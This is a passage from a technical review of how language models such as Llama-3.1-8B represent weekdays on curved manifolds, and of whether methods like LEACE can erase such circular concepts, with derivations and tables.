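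Fitting a curve requires labelled examples of many values and a way to order them. Wurgaft and colleagues could read the order of weekdays and months from the top two components, but they had to supply the order for letters and ages. They had only two prompts for most letters. They also don't know whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a comparable curve. Oozeer and colleagues offer a method that learns the geometry without labelled centroids or a prescribed cycle or sequence. On four arithmetic tasks, it reliably reached the target answer, but it followed more natural paths than other methods only when there were fewer possible answers.

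## Do positions between the stored values mean anything to the model?

A curve fitted to the weekdays is based on only seven measured points. The spline fills in the rest, so the curve includes a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday whether or not the model ever uses it. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that such positions represent real values of the concept. For example, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations smoothly between centroids such as Wednesday's and took the effect on the output as evidence that the curve influences the model's behaviour.

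The ring's shape doesn't show whether positions between the days mean anything to the model, because word statistics of the kind Karkada and colleagues describe could arrange the seven names in a circle with nothing between them. If those positions are meaningful, some ordinary text should produce activations that lie between two days, and moving an activation there should change the output in a way that fits an intermediate value, such as late on Monday night.

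Keeping the output on topic is a weaker standard. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steer models with points drawn evenly from the whole spline, including the stretches between days. They score the text on whether it mentions the concept and covers its range of values, so a point between Monday and Tuesday can score well even if the model only names one of the two days.

### "Very early" and "very late"

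Engels and colleagues noticed that the seven days on their rings sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate positions, they wrote texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day. They plotted Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations for these texts in the plane of the top two principal components for the plain day names. The "very early" versions lay towards the previous day and the "very late" versions towards the next, with similar shifts for "morning" and "evening".

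This is evidence for the first requirement, since the inputs are ordinary phrases and the shifts go the right way. But the test had no comparison phrases unrelated to time, and it didn't change the activations to see what the model would do.

If the ring were continuous, we could also predict how far apart two times should be. A week has 168 hours, so each hour would take up 2.14 degrees. If Monday's centroid stood for noon, 11 p.m. on Monday would be about 24 degrees further round, almost halfway to Tuesday's centroid.

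### Steps at layer 2, a smooth change at layer 28

Gupta and colleagues tested continuity mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, with checks in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues and moved activations around it in equal increments. Their prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They avoided questions about days because having to answer with a day's name could itself make the output change in steps. Day names receive 74 per cent of the next-token probability after such questions, but 2 per cent after these sentences.

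Equal steering steps at layer 2 had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed while the activation was near a day, but changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 changed the output much more smoothly. The unevenness from layer-2 steering grew through the later layers, so it doesn't arise only when the model turns its last activation into word probabilities.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, had found why the layer matters. In GPT-2 Large, they gradually blended the activation from one prompt into the activation from another that differed only in its last token. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the blend, then switched abruptly to the second's. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, became flatter, and the switch between them sharper, as the blend passed through more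 layers. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

A made-up function shows how small distortions build up. Suppose each layer takes a blend that is a fraction t of the way from Monday to Tuesday and moves it to 3t² − 2t³ of the way. A blend that starts 25 per cent of the way along is at 16 per cent after one layer, 7 per cent after two and 1 per cent after three. Real layers push blends towards the stored values more gradually, but an edit at layer 2 passes through most of the network, while one at layer 28 passes through very little.

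Steering in late layers can look smooth even if the model has seven separate weekday states. Close to the output, the scores for the next word are nearly a linear function of the activation, so gradually blending the activations for any two answers moves probability gradually from one to the other. Goodfire describes a step along the weekday output curve as a shift of probability from one day to its neighbour, but blending two unrelated words would produce the same kind of shift.

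Gupta and colleagues also repeated the test on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Changing activations at the day's token in layer 2 again gave steps, while changing them at the answer position in layer 28 gave a smooth curve. The two interventions differ in ring as well as layer, because the first acts on the ring for the day in the question and the second on the ring for the answer. It is hard to compare layers using the answer's ring alone, because the answer can't yet be read from the answer position at layer 2.

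If the response is flat around each day, an early rotation that misses the target by a few degrees should work almost as well as an exact one.

### A map with seven low regions

Steering follows one path, so Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity across the disc around the ring. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the layer-28 activation changes when each number in the layer-2 activation changes slightly. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, summarises the response to small changes in every direction. They calculated this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, up to 1.6 times the ring's radius.

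The map has seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day. They extend beyond the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gives the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model is between days than at the days, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
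| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The seven regions are only weakly separated when all directions count equally. In Llama, sensitivity is just 12 per cent higher between the days than at them, and in GPT-2 XL it is almost the same. The large effect is along the ring, where steering showed the same unevenness. The measurements are therefore strong evidence of steps around the ring in Llama and Mistral, but weaker evidence that positions between the days are unusual in general.

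The seven peaks might also arise because the vocabulary contains seven day names and nothing between them. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens, the seven names with and without a leading space, from the output before calculating the probabilities. The overall effect became much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens showed the same pattern. The tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were not day names, and their output vectors were no closer to those of the day names than random tokens' were. The day names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

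Even so, steps in the output don't prove that the ring holds only seven values. Later layers might round a continuous time to the nearest day because only the day matters for the rest of the sentence. Ruling this out requires looking at which inputs land between the days on the ring.

### Where Llama keeps the time of day

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days, and read the activation at the day's token. The first principal component almost entirely tracked the hour, and the second and third mostly tracked the day. The model does represent the time at the day's token, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The main axis for the hour was at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside it.

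A small part of the variation was inside the plane and reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen. Early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. On an evenly spaced continuous ring, 6.3 degrees would be just under three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

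They then tested whether moving around the ring changes the hour the model predicts. The prompts stopped just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated an average predicted hour from the next-token probabilities, counting 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring represented time continuously, moving halfway to the next day would shift the prediction by 12 hours.

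Moving the day's token up to halfway along the ring changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random change of the same size moved it by less than 0.03 hours. But a change of that size along the difference between late and early phrases, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction by −1.8 hours towards "early" and +1.1 hours towards "late". This is the clearest result in the paper because it shows that an edit of this size can move the prediction, but not when the edit follows the ring.

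### Undecided between two days

Positions between the days could instead represent uncertainty. For example, the activation might sit between Monday and Tuesday if a flight could leave on either day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They varied the wording over five levels, from certainty about one day to certainty about the other, and read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

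As the prompt became less certain, the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke, which is the 21 to 27 per cent fall in radius mentioned earlier. For days two apart, for example, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations were aligned with that day's spoke and moved outwards again as certainty increased.

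Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden this. If half the activations lie near Monday and half near Thursday, their mean lies between the two, even though no single activation does. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

The test is weakest for neighbouring days. Their spokes are so close together that the two groups of activations don't separate cleanly, and an intermediate position would be easier to mistake for scatter than it would be for any other pair.

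### Weekdays in ordinary text

Prompts about the time and about uncertainty test only two possible meanings of the in-between positions. To search more widely, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They used about a third of these to find the weekday plane and studied the other 32,799.

Subtracting each excerpt's mean over all seven days left seven clusters and cut the scatter from 0.65 ring radii to 0.23. Most of the original scatter came from contexts that move the whole ring. Neighbouring days are 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between them looked occupied before the subtraction.

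The subtraction would not have hidden a real movement around the ring. If some contexts rotated all the days by 20 degrees, the mean of the days would stay at the centre and the rotation would still be visible. If the remaining scatter is about equal in all directions, the typical angular error is roughly 9 degrees, while the midpoint between two neighbouring days is 26 degrees from each.

The sample has two limitations, though. English usually puts the part of the day after the day's name, as in "Monday evening", and these models process text from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect the word that follows. The excerpts also end only in day names, so they would miss other words that belong between days. The "weekend" cluster that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral 7B shows that something natural can occupy a gap between days, but it may be an eighth stored value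 rather than a point on a continuous scale.

### Is low sensitivity a sign of a natural state?

Gupta and colleagues name three limits on their conclusion. They studied only one concept, and because it takes discrete values, it may be especially likely to form discrete states. They used only one method of interpolation, so the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the path the spline takes. They also treated low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model produces naturally, a link nobody has firmly established.

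Earlier studies of plateaus support this link. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended activations from unrelated prompts after the first layer of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They found stable regions around the real activations, separated by sharp boundaries. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training, and randomly initialised models had none. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse-autoencoder features and found that these lacked the plateaus that surround real activations.

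These results suggest that natural activations tend to lie on plateaus, but they don't show that every point on a plateau is natural. The spokes on the weekday map continue out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. Ordinary activations are probably rare that far out, yet sensitivity is low there too.

Janiak and colleagues also found that steps don't appear between every pair of words. In the smallest model they tested, blending a sentence ending in "mist" into one ending in "dust" changed the output almost evenly, while unrelated endings gave a sharp jump. They think the even change means that similar prompts share one stable region. If so, the steps between weekdays suggest that Llama treats neighbouring days as distinct states. But the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger models, so it isn't a reliable basis for interpreting the steps in Llama-3.1-8B.

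### Concepts with closely spaced values

A concept with real values between its landmarks would be a better comparison. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model sees tokens rather than a page, but it has to predict where each line will end in text wrapped at a fixed width. To do this, it keeps a count of the characters since the last line break.

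The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping ranges, such as one that responds at about 35 to 55 characters and the next at about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active at once. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature. The positions between features therefore correspond to counts that occur in text.

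The model also doesn't clearly separate neighbouring counts. Probes trained to predict the count had a typical error of 5 characters, so the activations for 41, 42 and 43 overlap heavily. Weekday activations, by contrast, have wide gaps between days and little scatter within each day once the shift caused by context is removed.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the character count in the model's activations. In one prompt, lines had up to 50 characters and the current line had reached character 42, which left too little room for the next word, "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and editing only the six dimensions was enough to do so. The effect fits the meaning of the new count, which is the second requirement for continuity.

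They used measured averages for the replacements, so they didn't test interpolated points. But the counting curve makes such a test possible. A researcher could fit the curve to every tenth count, predict the activation for 42, and compare it with the real one. The same check isn't possible between Monday and Tuesday, because there is no day between them to hold out.

Release dates, which Modell recorded as decimal years, are also closely spaced. But the steering experiment described earlier used a very large multiplier and accepted any answer within two years, so it can't show whether nearby positions have distinct meanings.

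Images can be changed gradually. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gave vision-language models sequences of 11 images. In one, the color fades from yellow through orange to red, and in another, a standing man tilts until he is lying down. The intermediate images produced intermediate representations, although training on discrete words could have collapsed these into separate clusters. This meets the first requirement for continuity, but the sequences alone don't test the second.

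Ordered values don't guarantee a usable curve either. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for counting-style curves for bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. One-dimensional curves appeared when the model could compute the value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the value from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

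## What does linear concept erasure remove when a concept lies on a curve?

Steering and patching replace one value of a concept with another. Erasing is meant to remove the value entirely, either to stop a system from acting on something like a person's gender or to see how a model behaves without the concept. Linear concept erasure is meant only to stop linear probes from recovering the concept. Whether it removes a weekday circle depends largely on how the experimenter encodes the days as numbers.

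### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) builds on a property called linear guardedness. A set of activations linearly guards a label if no linear predictor of the label has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train classifiers.

For a label that names one of several classes, such as the seven days, guardedness is provably equivalent to every class having the same centroid. The proof that equal centroids imply guardedness starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output within a class equals its output at the class centroid. With a convex loss, replacing the varied outputs within each class by their average never increases the average loss. If all the centroids coincide, this replacement gives every class the same output, so some constant guess does at least as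 well as the predictor.

Conversely, suppose one centroid differs from the overall average. Adding a small linear term along that difference to the best constant prediction then lowers the cross-entropy, so the activations don't guard the label.

The condition also has a form that is easier to compute. Let Z_j be 1 for activations in class j and 0 otherwise. The covariance between the activation **x** and Z_j is

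Cov(**x**, Z_j) = P(class j) × (centroid of class j − overall average).

The centroids are therefore all equal exactly when these covariances are all zero. An eraser of the form **Px** + **b** works if **P** sends each of these vectors to zero.

### From repeated projections to one formula

Earlier methods searched for such a **P** step by step. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. R-LACE sets up an adversarial game between a projection and a linear predictor trained on what the projection leaves.

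INLP can remove far more than the concept. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Their method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed where the concept seemed to matter most, because INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. In a separate test on gender, R-LACE came close to complete erasure but took about 100 times as long as LEACE.

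LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Among all erasers of the form **Px** + **b** that achieve guardedness, it has the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the overall average, **μ**.
2. Whiten the result, which means rescaling it so that the activations vary equally in all directions.
3. Keep only the part in the subspace where the whitened activations covary with the label.
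4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract this part from the original activation.

As a formula,

**x**_new = **x** − **W**⁺**ΠW**(**x** − **μ**),

where **W** is the whitening matrix, **W**⁺ is its pseudoinverse and **Π** is the projection in the third step.

The earlier example of reading and writing directions shows why whitening helps. Its coordinates were (concept + other, other), where "other" is a quantity unrelated to the concept. Only the first coordinate covaries with the concept, so an ordinary perpendicular projection would set it to zero and leave (0, other). LEACE instead gives (other, other), which removes the concept and keeps the unrelated quantity in both coordinates. For a label with a single number, the LEACE formula reduces to measuring the concept with the reading direction and subtracting it along the writing direction.

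Directional ablation removes an activation's component along a steering vector. Unlike LEACE, it doesn't whiten the activations first. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods give the same result if the activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions. Real activations rarely meet those conditions.

### Erasing when the label is known

LEACE needs labels only while an experimenter fits it. Afterwards it applies the same map to every activation. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a variant that also uses the label of each activation at run time:

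**x**_new = **x** + **Σ**_XZ **Σ**_ZZ⁺(average label − label).

Here **Σ**_XZ is the covariance matrix between activation and label, and **Σ**_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the label. With one indicator per day, the formula reduces to subtracting the day's centroid and adding the overall average. This is the same kind of edit as steering with a difference of centroids, with the middle of the ring as the target.

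Oracle LEACE changes activations less than LEACE does because it moves each day's cluster to the center and keeps the variation within the cluster. LEACE removes all variation along the erased directions, including variation unrelated to the day.

However, an edit that depends on the label can leave traces of it. Suppose a number is always 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 in one class and 0.6 in another. The class is hard to guess from the number. If both classes are equally common, Oracle LEACE adds 0.05 to every number in the first class and subtracts 0.05 from every number in the second. The first class now has values of 0.05 and 1.05, and the second has −0.05 and 0.95. The averages are equal, but a non-linear classifier can identify the class every time.

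EleutherAI saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than those trained on the original data. They suspect the method is most useful in a frozen model, which can't adapt to the traces. Plain LEACE can't add label information this way because its output depends only on the activation.

### Three ways to label a weekday

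The covariance with the label determines what LEACE removes, so different labels for the same seven days produce different erasers. The results below are derived from the formula, not measured in a model, and assume that all days are equally common and that any noise is the same in every direction. Under these assumptions, LEACE on a flat circle is a perpendicular projection.

The simplest label is the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. It has a covariance of −0.50 with the cosine and −1.04 with the sine, so LEACE removes the single direction (0.43, 0.90). The direction at right angles to it survives, and the days have these positions along it:

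| Days | Remaining coordinate |
|---|---|
| Monday and Sunday | 0.90 |
| Tuesday and Saturday | 0.22 |
| Wednesday and Friday | −0.62 |
| Thursday | −1.00 |

The numbers of the two days in each pair add up to 6, so their average is always 3. Thursday's number is also 3. Therefore, on a noise-free circle, no probe of any kind can predict the day's number with a lower mean squared error than always guessing 3 gives.

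A linear classifier can still recognise Thursday every time and narrow any other day down to two. It therefore names the right day in four cases out of seven, or 57 per cent, compared with 14 per cent by chance. This is consistent with the theorem. Belrose and colleagues extend LEACE to labels with arbitrary numerical values, but for these the guarantee covers only the squared error in predicting those values, not a classifier that predicts the day itself.

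The starting day also determines which distinctions survive. If the count begins with Sunday, then Sunday is paired with Saturday, Monday with Friday, and Tuesday with Thursday, leaving Wednesday alone. The weekend days are then at 0.90 and all the others are at 0.22 or below, so a linear probe could still separate the weekend from the working week perfectly after erasure.

Using the cosine and sine as the label avoids this problem, because LEACE then removes both directions of a flat circle. But if the loop bends out of its plane, its second and third harmonics remain, because over seven equally common days they have no covariance with the first harmonic's cosine and sine. Each of these two harmonics places the seven days at seven different points, and a linear probe can recover the day from either.

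Suppose, as before, that the second and third harmonics have 52 and 35 per cent of the first one's radius. Together they account for 28 per cent of the variance between the centroids. Erasing the first harmonic leaves neighbouring days 1.06 first-harmonic radii apart, and the closest pairs, which are days three apart such as Monday and Thursday, 0.71 radii apart. If activations scattered as much in the remaining planes as Gupta and colleagues measured in the weekday plane, choosing the nearest centroid would give the right day about 97 per cent of the time. This rule is linear, so an experimenter who erased only the sine and cosine could miss how much information about the day a linear classifier could still recover.

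The third option is a one-hot label, which has seven indicators, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. LEACE then makes all seven centroids equal. This removes six dimensions if the loop has all three harmonics, but only two if the loop is a flat circle. The cosines and sines of all three harmonics would work equally well as labels, because those six functions and a constant can reproduce any pattern over seven days.

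| Label | Directions removed | What a linear reader can recover from a flat circle | What it can recover from a loop with three harmonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day number | 1 | Thursday, or one of three pairs | All seven days |
| Cosine and sine | 2 | Nothing | All seven days |
| One-hot | 2 or 6 | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two columns do not account for noise. Erasing the day number from a loop with three harmonics removes only one of its six directions. The seven centroids stay distinct in the other five, so all seven days remain readable.

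### The cost of a finer label

One-hot labels are the natural choice for a cyclic concept, but erasing with them can remove more dimensions as the number of values grows. Erasing the month can remove up to 11 dimensions, and erasing the hour of the day up to 23. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) covers the extreme case where the label is itself a whole embedding. If the covariance matrix between activation and label is invertible, the only map that satisfies LEACE's condition sends every activation to the same point, even when some of the covariances are small.

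*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reduces the loss of other information by requiring LEACE's eraser to preserve the activations' covariance with a second label. This can't preserve every related concept. For example, erasing a one-hot label for the day of the week also erases the distinction between weekends and working days, because the difference between the weekend and weekday averages is a combination of the differences between single-day averages, which the eraser has to remove.

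Removing the weekday plane should affect the time of day much less. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), removing one direction leaves another feature's direction with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main axis for the hour is at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, so removing that plane by orthogonal projection would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the axis's length. This calculation covers only the plane, and the higher harmonics might overlap more with the hour.

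All these guarantees apply only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that on new data, errors in the estimated covariances can leave some linear dependence, so a probe can still beat chance. The risk is considerable for weekdays because activations from the 49 questions used in several experiments can vary in at most 48 of the thousands of directions in a model's activation space, and LEACE leaves directions with no variation unchanged. If the activations for a new sentence contain information about the day outside those 48 directions, an eraser fitted to the questions will not remove it.

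### When non-linear readers fail too

LEACE promises nothing about non-linear readers, but in one favourable case it stops them as well. Suppose every activation is the centroid for its day plus noise, and the noise has the same distribution for all seven days:

**x** = **c**_day + **n**.

One-hot LEACE multiplies the activation by a matrix **P** and adds a constant. It makes the centroids equal, so **Pc**_day is the same vector for every day. The result is therefore

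**x**_new = constant + **Pn**.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the day. No probe, however complex, can therefore recover the day from this activation, and neither can the model's later layers. This is also true when the day affects the noise, as long as those effects lie entirely within the directions that LEACE removes, because they then disappear along with the centroids.

The weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B seems close to this case. Changing the preceding text mostly moves all seven days together, which is the permitted kind of noise. It also changes the ring's size somewhat. This moves each day in a different direction, directly towards or away from the centre, but all of these movements stay within the dimensions the ring already spans.

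Shifts caused by the time of day also depend on the day, because an early hour moves each activation backwards around the ring, and that direction differs from day to day. Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in prompts that varied only the hour and the day. Differences between days accounted for 91 and 97 per cent of the variation along the two components that define the weekday plane. LEACE would flatten both components, which would also remove the variation within each day, whereas Oracle LEACE would keep that variation. Oracle LEACE would move all the clusters to the middle, but Monday's would still stretch in one direction and Wednesday's almost at right angles to it, so a non-linear probe might be able to recover the day from the direction of the stretch.

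Ordinary text is less favourable to erasure than these balanced prompts. If writing that mentions Sunday covers a narrower range of subjects than writing that mentions Tuesday, the activations for Sunday will vary less in directions unrelated to the ring. Making the centroids equal does not remove that difference.

### When LEACE changes nothing

A circle also provides a simple case in which linear erasure fails completely. Place the 24 hours around a flat circle, 15 degrees apart, with midnight at (1, 0). Suppose the concept to erase is whether the time is close to 0:00 or 12:00, as opposed to 6:00 or 18:00. Taking only the exact hours gives these positions:

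| Class | Hours | Positions | Average | Squared first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 12 | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| B | 6 and 18 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

If the hours within each class are equally common, the two class averages are equal. The activations then already guard the label, their covariance with it is zero, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. However, the square of the first coordinate still separates the classes perfectly. This remains true if each class also includes the hours on either side, with the squared coordinate at least 0.93 in class A and at most 0.07 in class B.

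This is also a derivation, but the pattern could easily arise with real concepts. For example, a label separating December and June from March and September would behave the same way on a month circle.

Bending the circle by adding a second harmonic doesn't solve the problem. The second harmonic contains cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1, so a linear probe can read the squared coordinate. The class averages then differ, and LEACE removes the direction in which they differ. But it leaves the first harmonic intact, and a nonlinear probe can still get the squared coordinate by squaring cos θ.

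LEACE does remove the whole ring if the experimenter labels each of the 24 hours separately, because their centroids then all differ. This also removes the distinction between the two classes, provided the noise meets the condition above. The two-class label fails because it groups hours whose positions cancel out when averaged.

LEACE would fail even with the finest labels if the activations for each value cancelled out. For instance, if half of all contexts rotated the weekday ring by 180 degrees, each day's centroid would be at the ring's centre and LEACE would remove nothing. Gupta and colleagues found that the ring keeps much the same orientation across contexts, so this is unlikely to be a problem for weekdays in Llama.

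LEACE removes the signal in the class averages, but removing differences in how the classes spread out takes a further step (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026, *MANCE*). Kernel, quadratic and density-matching erasers all try to remove more than the averages.

There is little evidence on how much models use such differences. Some weak evidence comes from a reader's comment on the forum post *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*. The reader had removed the difference between the averages of two structural classes in a protein model, and reports that a further edit aimed at the shape of the classes lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2 per cent.

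### Has anyone erased a circle and tested the model?

No published experiment appears to have used LEACE or a similar method to erase the weekday, month or hour circle in a language model and then tested the model's answers. Engels et al. and Feucht et al. changed the value on a circle rather than erasing the circle. The closest erasure experiments concern number circles, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark removed from GPT-J, or curves with two ends.

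*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested small models trained on modular addition and subtraction in artificial languages. It examined components that vary periodically with the sum or difference of the two inputs. Keeping a small set of these components preserved the models' solution, and removing the set cut average accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points. These models learned only this kind of arithmetic, so they had less chance than a large language model to develop a second way to compute the answer.

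Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the character-counting curve from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took the average activation for each count, found the top principal components of these averages, and set the activations' values along them to zero at one early layer. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count components made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the damage was specific to the behaviour that should need the count. The test doesn't guarantee that the count was gone, because even removing the top six components would leave 5 per cent of the variance between the averages available to a linear probe.

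*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it formed a similar curve while learning to predict line breaks in artificial text. Removing the character-count subspace had no effect early in training, but the subspace's influence grew as the curve formed.

Applying LEACE to a weekday circle would also be difficult because the day doesn't stay at a single layer or token. Attention copies it to the end of the prompt, and an MLP can turn a non-linear trace, such as a squared coordinate, into one that a linear reader can use. Belrose and colleagues address part of this with concept scrubbing, in which they fit LEACE at the first layer, run the edited activations through that layer, fit LEACE again to the result, and continue to the last layer.

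Using concept scrubbing to erase part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. An older eraser, which also equalises the centroids but doesn't adjust for correlations within the activations, raised it to 3.24. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the eraser, and a behavioural test on weekdays would need similar comparisons.

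The other difficulty is choosing a label that matches what the model represents at each position. Just after layer 18, the last token in Llama-3.1-8B represents a sum on circles with decimal periods, so erasing the answer's weekday there could recreate the problem with the hours. Suppose Monday counts as 1 and durations run from one to seven days. Wednesday is then the answer for a sum of 3, which two prompts produce, and a sum of 10, which five prompts produce. LEACE makes the average over all seven prompts equal to the overall average, but it doesn't do this for each sum. If the sums remain distinct, their averages lie on opposite sides of the overall average, and the average for 3 is two and a half times as far from it as the average for 10.

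Erasing a one-hot weekday should leave some distinctions between sums intact. If the planes of the six decimal circles don't overlap, they span 11 dimensions, because the circle with period 2 needs only one, and the erasure removes at most six of them. Later layers convert sums into days by a non-linear process, so the model might still answer correctly even though no linear probe could recover the weekday at that position. Labelling the activations by their sum would instead make the averages for all 13 possible sums equal, which would remove up to 12 dimensions.

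## Can non-linear erasure remove what linear erasure leaves?

LEACE only stops linear probes from recovering a concept, but the later layers of a model are not linear. Non-linear erasure has the harder goal of making the edited activations statistically independent of the concept. If the edited activations have the same distribution for Monday as for Thursday, neither a probe nor the rest of the model can use them to tell the two days apart.

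Sending every activation to the same point would achieve this, but it would also remove all other information. The methods below try to reach or approach independence while keeping as much of that other information as possible.

### The least that erasure can cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper limit on what can survive. Let A be the concept, X the original activation and Z the edited one. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures how much Z reveals about A, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Because the eraser sees only X,

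I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The second term can't exceed H(X | A), the information left in the activation once the concept's value is known. Perfect erasure therefore removes at least as much information as the original activation held about the concept.

The 49 weekday questions combine seven days with seven durations. If all 49 activations differ and are equally common, they carry 5.61 bits of information, 2.81 of them about the day. A perfect eraser could keep the other 2.81 bits by retaining only the duration. According to the paper, no eraser can reach the limit on some datasets. The paper's proofs assume that no activation occurs with two different values of the concept.

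The limit is on the amount of information, regardless of what it describes. Anything computed from Z must also be independent of the erased concept, so no correlated concept can survive intact. For example, if most of the nurses in a dataset are women, an activation that clearly identifies a nurse also reveals something about gender.

### Removing a direction after a non-linear map

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended the adversarial game of R-LACE to non-linear readers. Their method has three steps:

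1. Convert each activation to a new set of features that includes non-linear combinations of its numbers. A kernel, which is a formula for the similarity of two activations, determines these features.
2. Find and remove the feature direction that a linear predictor of the concept relies on.
3. Train a small network to turn the original activation into one whose features match the edited ones.

The first two steps help only partly in the earlier example of hours on a circle, where LEACE changed nothing. Adding the squares of the coordinates as features exposes the difference between the class containing midnight and noon and the one containing 6:00 and 18:00.

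| Hour | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² | x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12:00 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6:00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 18:00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The classes now have different averages in the last two columns. LEACE applied to these four features sets both squares to 0.5 for every hour, so a linear reader of the features can't tell the classes apart. A reader can still recover the class by squaring x₁, as on the bent circle. Midnight now has x₁ = 1 but a value of 0.5 in the x₁² column. No real activation can have both values, so the third step can only approximate the edit.

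In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) object more generally that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against predictors that are linear in that space.

Ravfogel and colleagues had found the same weakness in experiments on erasing gender from GloVe word embeddings. Before erasure, every kernel classifier could predict gender with more than 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using exactly the same kernel averaged 59 per cent, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98 per cent. A network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel was used for erasure, and combining several kernels gave no better protection.

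The erasure did little damage to other information. In a test on BERT, for example, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent. But this is weak evidence that the erasure was precise when a different probe can still recover the concept.

### Matching the spread as well as the average

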